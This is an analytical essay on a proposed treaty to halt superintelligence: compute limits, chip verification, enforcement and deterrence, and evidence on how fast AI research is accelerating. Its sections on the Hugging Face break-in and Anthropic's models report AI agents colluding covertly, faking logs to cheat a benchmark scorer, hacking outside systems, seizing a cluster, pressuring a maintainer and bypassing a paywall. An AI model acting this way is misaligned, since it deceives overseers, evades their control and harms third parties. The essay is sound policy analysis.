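The draft would ban new training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more and require permission for those above 10^22. The ban starts at about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. For existing models, many of which anyone can download, they would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

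The draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s at a site that inspectors monitor, because inspectors can count chips more easily than operations. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they work together on the same job.

An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and a training run might use half of that capacity. At that rate, sixteen H100s would perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second and would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about two weeks to reach 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate half these times because they assume the chips use less precise numbers, which doubles their speed.

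Larger clusters are much faster. The times below assume the slower speed, and the last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think a cluster of each size would be to find.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
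| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Challenging |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in about three weeks, and inspectors might not find it in time. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China, so 1% of the lower figure would be enough for such a cluster. But a run that only just broke the ban would use less compute than DeepSeek-V3 did, and a run a hundred times as large would take the same cluster more than six years. The low threshold therefore leaves some room for inspectors to miss violations, provided nobody finds much better training methods.

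The limit on existing models looks easier to evade. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips, which the draft allows, could give a downloaded model 10^23 FLOP of further training in about five months. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double the training time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes many of these numbers as guesses that need further study.

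### Finding the chips

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared site if necessary, and give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely, much as they already rent computing power from cloud providers.

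The biggest data centres would be hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the power lines that supply them are visible in satellite pictures. A government could disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, but inspectors could visit the smelters. To find smaller clusters, the police would have to search sales records, interview technicians and pose as buyers on the black market. Member states would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

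New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips. Inspectors could record what leaves each one. This would work less well as China's own chip industry grew, unless China let inspectors into its factories too.

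Once the council had approved a challenge inspection, the accused state would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours, and until then inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could apparently each veto an inspection of their own sites. The version on the book's website gives them no such veto, because a council of 15 states could order an inspection by majority vote. That would make it harder for either country to cheat, but they would be less likely to accept it.

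### What inspectors can already do

Governments already have the tools to locate large data centres, track chips from the factory and put inspectors and cameras inside a building. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment. Inspectors can also confirm that chips are off, and the draft requires owners to switch off chips whenever nobody can verify what the chips are doing.

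It is harder to tell what a working chip is doing without learning its owner's secrets. Scher described three approaches and said all were at an early stage. Engineers could build monitoring into the chips, but a government that owned the chips might be able to tamper with it. The draft relies on a 2024 estimate that developing chips secure enough for this purpose would take two to five years, and it expresses hope that engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two.

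Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. During training, the groups constantly exchange updates to the model, while chips running a finished model exchange much less data. Slow connections would therefore let people use existing AI but make large training runs very inefficient. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken this check, so the draft bans research on them.

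In the remaining approach, owners record their computations and inspectors repeat a sample on other machines. If an owner falsified 50 of 1,000 records, inspectors who repeated 50 of the computations at random would have a better than 90% chance of catching at least one false record. They would still have to make sure that the owner had recorded all of its work.

Scher considers the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The draft would restrict work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, but would let researchers build AI for uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview many of these people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. A few researchers with ordinary computers could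 still develop a new approach to AI without anyone noticing.

Governments could therefore use existing tools to begin a halt on large training runs, but they would have to accept many inspectors and probably many idle chips. Better verification would make the halt cheaper and less intrusive. Scher and colleagues are much less sure that anyone could check whether a highly capable model was doing forbidden research, which is one reason they want the halt to begin before such models exist.

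### The price of staying out

The first step would be to restrict chip sales to states outside the agreement. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Members could normally trade AI chips with each other under supervision. Both founders would have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, because a country might join, build factories and leave.

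Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would be watching, unless the members forbade that too. Renting would help a hospital that wanted to use existing AI, and it would give the hospital's government less reason to build its own data centres. The embargo would work slowly, since an outsider could keep using its existing chips until they wore out or became obsolete, typically after a few years. It would work best against a country with few chips and no means of making them.

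If an outsider kept working towards superintelligence, members could freeze its assets, restrict trade, refuse visas to its citizens and appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member would need credible evidence and would have to use no more force than necessary. It could not occupy territory permanently or try to overthrow a government, and it would have to announce what would make it stop. In an emergency, it could take these actions without trying sanctions first.

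Members that cheated would face the same measures, and the council could also make them surrender chips. But a founder caught cheating could probably veto any official finding against itself. The other founder would then have to decide alone whether to impose sanctions or attack, relying on its own intelligence and on the technical body's reports, which both founders would receive in full.

Members could leave with 12 months' notice, but they would have to give up their large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or let inspectors destroy them. They would also remain open to attack if they later worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote these terms with North Korea in mind. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A great power might keep its chips anyway, so Scher and colleagues also suggest safeguards such as switches that would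 let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. A government that relied on those chips for hospitals or defence would have good reason to refuse such a switch.

### Would force prevent a war or start one?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that many governments would refuse to join a treaty. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they argue that any government that understood the danger would want to join and help enforce it to save its own people. A government might refuse if it thought, for example, that superintelligence had a 95% chance of bringing it wealth and power and only a 5% chance of killing everyone. Other countries could change that calculation by warning that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival.

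Yudkowsky and Soares think force might be necessary if a warning failed, even at the risk of war. They point out that the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Yudkowsky had already written in a 2023 Time magazine article, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes, that countries in an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

An airstrike could start the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The two countries most likely to build a superintelligence could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, and that attacks on each other's data centres could escalate to nuclear war. Force is therefore more plausible against a smaller country than against the powers that matter most.

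Strikes can also fail. Within two weeks of the American attack, Iran suspended its cooperation with international nuclear inspectors, which made its programme harder to monitor. Intelligence may also be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Suppose a government believed a secret project had a 90% chance of killing everyone, but only one in five of the sites it suspected housed such a project. Attacking one of these sites would remove, on average, at most an 18% chance of killing everyone, and less if the owners could rebuild.

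The draft's legal argument is also open to challenge. It treats an attack on a superintelligence project as self-defence, but the UN Charter article it cites refers to an armed attack. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel said was a threat. A country that had never signed the treaty would see an attack on its data centre as an act of war, regardless of what the members had agreed.

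The risk of war is a strong reason not to use force on mere suspicion, but not necessarily a reason for a treaty to rule force out. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a country would be in even greater danger if it did nothing. A credible threat of force might also make an attack unnecessary. The threat would be more credible if the treaty defined what would provoke a strike and inspectors could confirm a violation before anyone attacked.

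### Sabotage without a treaty

States may threaten one another's AI projects even if they never sign an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a great power would not let a rival use AI to gain permanent dominance. It could start by secretly damaging the rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If each side expected this, neither would try for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers MAIM a possible default outcome, but one that would be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

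The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim would strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM, by contrast, would stop a project before it succeeded, so it would not depend on a victim's ability to retaliate.

Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the red line. MIRI replies that companies approach fully autonomous research gradually, giving AI a little more of the work each year, so there may never be an obvious moment to act, and by the time a rival noticed, it could be too late.

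Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. The United States has not specified which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, yet no one has brought down the grid. They also expect AI that automates its own development to need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. Ambiguity may well discourage an obvious bid for dominance, but it is less useful against a company that believes it is only improving its coding assistant.

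States also have to know what their rivals are doing. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect until inspections begin. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would involve poor information and surprises, with or without MAIM. They are right, but this does not show that MAIM would make those dangers manageable.

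Another objection is that sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is still useful, because a country that had to protect its data centres would have less money for research, and early attacks would warn it that worse ones might follow.

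Stronger protection could make the situation more dangerous, however. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten one another only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal powerful models, and governments may struggle to explain to voters why they left their most valuable technology exposed.

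Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance of serious Chinese sabotage and, if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks would delay AI by at least six months. These are rough personal estimates, but they suggest that MAIM is not a reliable way to produce a halt.

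MIRI would keep deterrence but draw the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments can observe both more easily than automated research, and would have more time to respond. The limits would be much the same as the treaty's, but enforced only by threats. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will eventually persuade states to accept inspections. Deterrence could therefore lead to a treaty, but it would be safer to agree on inspections before the first attack.

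### Agreeing on when to brake

Wagman thinks a pact between the United States and China need not depend on trust, and in September 2026 described what it could contain. The two countries would agree on early warning signs, such as rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of chips. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, they would both slow or pause specified kinds of development. They would not have to share views on privacy or censorship, or negotiate a permanent speed limit for AI.

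Wagman accepts that no one could detect all cheating, but thinks inspectors could make it risky and expensive enough that complying would be the better choice. She once helped lead international work against money laundering. In that field, an intergovernmental task force lists countries with weak controls, and banks then become warier of dealing with them. Countries could put similar pressure on a state that refused to join an AI agreement, without using military force. This would have less effect on a government that expected superintelligence to bring it enormous wealth.

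Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends the opposite order, with experts from both countries first exchanging research regularly and discussing red lines only after they had rebuilt some trust. That may produce better-informed rules, but the Cold War suggests that trust need not come first. The 1987 missile treaty let American and Soviet inspectors work outside each other's former missile factories for 13 years, weighing trucks and sometimes X-raying them.

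However, most of Wagman's warning signs are harder to recognise than a missile. Foreign governments might notice a jump in chip use from outside the laboratories, but they would need people inside to learn how much research AI was doing or whether it was deceiving its testers. American companies have started to invite independent evaluators in. For the pact to work between rivals, American and Chinese companies would probably also have to admit inspectors from each other's countries.

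## How near is the danger said to be, and on what evidence?

In autumn 2026, the argument about timing centred on one of the warning signs on Wagman's list, rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself. Nobody can directly measure how far off superintelligence is, because nobody knows what it would take to build it. People who expect it within a few years rely mainly on evidence that AI has begun to speed up the work of improving AI. They also point to incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, have escaped their developers' control.

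### How progress could speed itself up

Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". But progress can speed up well before then. An Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now try far more. If some of those extra ideas work, the next model will be better and will help the researchers more than the last one did.

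Several things could slow this down. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a faster programmer may spend longer waiting for chips to become available. The easiest improvements tend to come first, so each new one takes more work. Somebody also has to judge which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

The part of the work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster the whole can go. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can get at most twice as much done. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, uses similar reasoning to show that the amount of code a company writes can increase much more than its research progress does.

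A simple calculation shows how much depends on these limits. Suppose a company has just made as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, and that each further advance of that size changes its speed by the same factor.

| Effect of each two years' worth of progress on speed | Time needed for the next eight years' worth |
|---|---|
| Doubles it | 11 months |
| Raises it by a quarter | 28 months |
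| None | 4 years |
| Lowers it by a fifth, as ideas get harder to find | 7 years |

The factors are invented, and nobody knows whether eight years' worth of progress would be enough to reach superintelligence. But two forecasters could agree completely on how fast AI is improving today and still disagree by years about what happens next.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up in AI development comes from a single company. METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of training compute, staffing and AI use, along with test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October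 2025. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

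Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, or that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times what it was before without AI's contribution. But METR thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

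Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR says that the evidence it saw often had several plausible interpretations, and that readers have to rely on its judgement more than it would like. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One member of its team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

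Other sources offer some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used METR's tests of publicly available models and found that abilities relevant to AI R&D are rising quickly but getting harder to measure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This does not show that acceleration will continue, since a bottleneck may become obvious only when a company reaches it.

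### What a doubling would mean for researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the training methods use that compute. If the two used to contribute equally to progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to become twice as fast. If efficiency used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

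Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, and uses a standard economic formula in which output is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power, three times as many discoveries would therefore need nine (3²) times as much labour. Under a range of assumptions, she estimates that it would take between four and nine times as much. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because several months of faster progress will already have used up some of the easier ideas.

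Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls on the company's messaging system, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. In May, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, it found that the small sample and the framing of the questions made the answers weak evidence about the level of risk.

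Cotra's figure also depends heavily on her starting estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before and efficiency used to contribute half, the same formula gives a little over three times the labour, before any allowance for harder ideas. That would still be a large change in how people do research, but much weaker evidence that AI is close to doing the research without them.

### Anthropic's own threshold

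Anthropic had defined dramatic acceleration in advance. Under its safety policy of July 2026, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

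Anthropic then told prospective shareholders that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing to sell shares, it said it had done so. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, an expectation is enough.

The announcement is therefore a forecast by people who know the company's plans, not a second measurement alongside METR's. The two also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic was unusually slow for part of that period, progress could be twice METR's baseline but less than twice the company's fastest earlier sustained rate.

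### Where AI's judgement falls short

If AI already wrote all the code, judgement would be the limit that mattered most. As Brinsa points out, someone still has to decide which experiment to run next, even when the last one gave a clear answer. METR's estimate is little guide to this kind of judgement, and the evidence of a speed-up is strongest for tasks that people can specify clearly and grade.

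METR's review in May also considered Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR thought the company's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields. Anthropic has since built stronger models, so the finding may be out of date.

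That summer two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, handed much of a large research project to AI. They had six days to study about 1,300 records of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, most of which were extremely long. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis and used about $400,000 worth of credits. The model wrote well over a thousand pages, many of them hard to follow, and often failed to pick out the most important findings. It also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

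The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but they said they could not have done the work in six days without it. Better instructions helped somewhat. A single project cannot show how well AI does research in general, and this one involved interpreting records rather than inventing a training method. Still, a laboratory could not safely leave its choice of experiments to a model that overlooks the main result.

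AI can speed up research a great deal despite these faults, because it lets people test far more ideas while they choose the problems and reject the bad answers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found the same division of labour at Anthropic, where AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". There is fairly strong evidence that AI speeds up human researchers, but weaker evidence that it will soon replace them, which would require the present faults to disappear quickly.

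### A forecast that moved by more than a year

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the authors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%. Such an AI would be close to superintelligence as defined here, although it could beat the experts without being substantially smarter than they are.

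AI Futures Project's forecasts had been getting shorter all year, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It is easier to reach than replacing the best researchers. Before the update, even the author who expected that replacement soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

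The main evidence for the November change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's assessment, Anthropic's announcement and this forecast all depend heavily on what is happening inside that company, so they are not three separate reasons to expect superintelligence soon. If the speed-up there turned out to be a factor of 1.3 instead of 2, all three would look less alarming.

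The forecasters must also assume how acceleration compounds, which METR did not measure. Cotra calls it a "naive extrapolation" to conclude that acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, and her own calculation includes the diminishing returns that could make that conclusion wrong. The evidence suggests that superintelligence could arrive before 2028, and governments should plan for that possibility. But the evidence does not make this the most likely outcome, given that in October Anthropic still needed people for the most important parts of training.

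### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, when these forecasts still gave longer timelines, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Campaigners for a halt have since cited the attack as evidence that the danger has already arrived. The records that Wijk and colleagues studied came from the agents involved.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code, or flag. Many of the exercises could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but let the agents download software from an internal store called Artifactory.

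On 8 July an agent with an impossible task used folder names in Artifactory to leave a message that other agents could read. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to calculate any flag without doing the exercise. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. They expected the scorer to disqualify agents that had already seen a flag by cheating, so they called those agents "poisoned".

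The agents therefore began working together to deceive the scorer. One assigned work to hundreds of others. Some gave up their own chances of passing so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked, and some learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. At least 7% of the records the investigators examined contained such faked entries, though all those they spotted were small, obvious tests.

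On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details left exposed on the internet. The next day agents used them to run commands on the company's servers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to help the group. The check they were trying to evade did not exist, and iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that they had spent days on a futile effort.

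Agents left their first message in Artifactory on 12 May, during training. An internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity later that month, but the people who dealt with an Artifactory failure in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests. A security alert finally led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

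The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, but it was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Carelessness or a warning shot?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Theo Bearman, an AI policy researcher quoted by Common Dreams, used the same phrase. OpenAI said that capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had ordered, and that it would pace the development of capabilities when its safeguards could not keep up.

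The computer scientist Cal Newport disagreed in July, before the detailed reports came out. AI systems in ExploitGym are told to break into computers, so he was not surprised that they did. He thought the real problem was that OpenAI had been sloppy in running such tests without adequate barriers, and he cited press reports that OpenAI had been warned and was cutting corners to catch up with Anthropic.

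Much of this has held up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. Some of the causes, such as impossible exercises and a shared store that could reach the internet, are also fairly easy to remove. But Newport believed that a system had simply gone to fetch the answers, and did not know that more than a thousand agents had organised themselves against their testers' wishes and had been communicating since May. Carelessness is also not very reassuring if competition caused it, because that competition is still going on.

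Platformer dismissed the idea that OpenAI had staged the attack for publicity, because any benefit would hardly outweigh the risk of being seen to lose control of a model. The newsletter essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, says in Scientific American that such testing is normal, but that models have become powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems. The disclosed damage in this case was limited.

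The break-in is strong evidence about present AI because a leading developer lost control of its agents, did not realise it for weeks, and needed an outside investigation to help explain why they acted as they did. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so a rule requiring tests before public release would not have prevented the attack.

The episode is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents were trying to pass an exam and misunderstood how OpenAI marked it. The investigators did not report any attempt by the agents to prevent people from shutting them down, and once OpenAI knew what was happening, it could end their runs and lock away the model. The episode does not show how long it will take to build a system that people could not stop.

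OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information because these might be useful to the group. People who fear superintelligence have long predicted that an AI with almost any goal would seek such resources. The agents had also learned to cheat during training, though no one intended it. A developer that cannot yet prevent such behaviour in a model with poor judgement has little basis for promising to prevent it in a much more capable one.

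Anthropic's models have behaved similarly. Bot Mutiny lists a UK government test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and an internal project at Anthropic in which Claude, without being asked, bypassed a paywall to obtain vote counts from Georgia. The British testers found no evidence of harm outside the test. These cases suggest that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, but they are no more useful than the break-in for estimating when the danger will arrive.

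### What researchers said in September

Researchers' public warnings that September focused on the use of AI in AI research. Bengio and others worried about how companies would use their strongest systems internally. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the first concern he named was AI's growing role in building its successors. On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a US Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management.

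In July, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representative Casar called it "extremely alarming" and asked for mandatory independent testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation, according to The National (2026). By late September he and Senator Sanders had gone further and proposed their ban on superintelligence. Two of the precursors it would forbid, deception and self-modification, match the worries that the incident and the researchers had raised.

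President Trump and Speaker Johnson heard many of the same warnings and continued to treat the loss of America's lead over China as the greater danger. In September neither side could cite METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came out in November. Politicians had to judge the danger from a hacking incident, which gave little evidence of how near it was, and from forecasts by experts who had seen more of the evidence than the politicians had.

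## Why not wait until the danger is clearer?

Politicians who had seen so little evidence of how near the danger was could reasonably have asked for more time. Campaigners for a halt answer that governments would risk too much by waiting, even if superintelligence is a long way off.

### Warnings that may not come

Scher and colleagues note that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop a dangerous capability. Once trained, such a system could do harm simply by running, so governments would have to control its use as well as further training. Controlling its use would take more invasive measures, because a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. They conclude that governments should stop training before a dangerous model exists, and so before anyone can be sure that one is coming.

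A model that could do AI research would be especially hard to contain, because it could find more efficient training methods, which would weaken any later limit on hardware. Models can also become more capable after training, when users discover better ways to prompt them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would watch for this.

The claim about prediction is only partly right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single capability scale and found that the best models had improved fairly steadily. Extending the trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the next year's models. Governments can therefore forecast roughly how well models will score, but they cannot tell which score would mean a model could escape human control, because no model has reached that point.

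A company may also not know how powerful a new method is until it has used it to build a large model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that some methods look unimpressive in small experiments and show their full value only in large training runs.

But this argument does not settle when to stop. It would have justified a halt in 2020 just as well, and the models built since then have not caused a catastrophe. Justifying a halt now requires the further premise that the next few generations of models could be dangerous. The evidence for that premise is about how fast AI research is speeding up, and it is disputed.

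### A halt that gets harder to check

Another argument against waiting is that a halt will become harder to check as training methods improve and chips spread. If both trends continue, work that needs a visible data centre today will eventually fit in an ordinary office, and a halt will be almost impossible to verify.

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leaves those below 10^22 unmonitored. However, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls each year. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly fall, based on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and Ho and colleagues later estimated a sixfold fall. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22 after about 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate.

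| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^24 FLOP to fall to 10^22 | Time until one chip can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 6.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 9 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |

The last column matters because the draft lets people keep up to 16 unmonitored H100 chips. To give the same protection at the threefold rate, governments would have to track single chips after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that home computers would eventually become dangerous too, but they doubt anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

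The sixfold figure is very uncertain. To calculate it, Ho and colleagues needed to know how much capability improves with compute alone, but they had suitable data for only three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family, the yearly fall could be anywhere from zero to 50-fold. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

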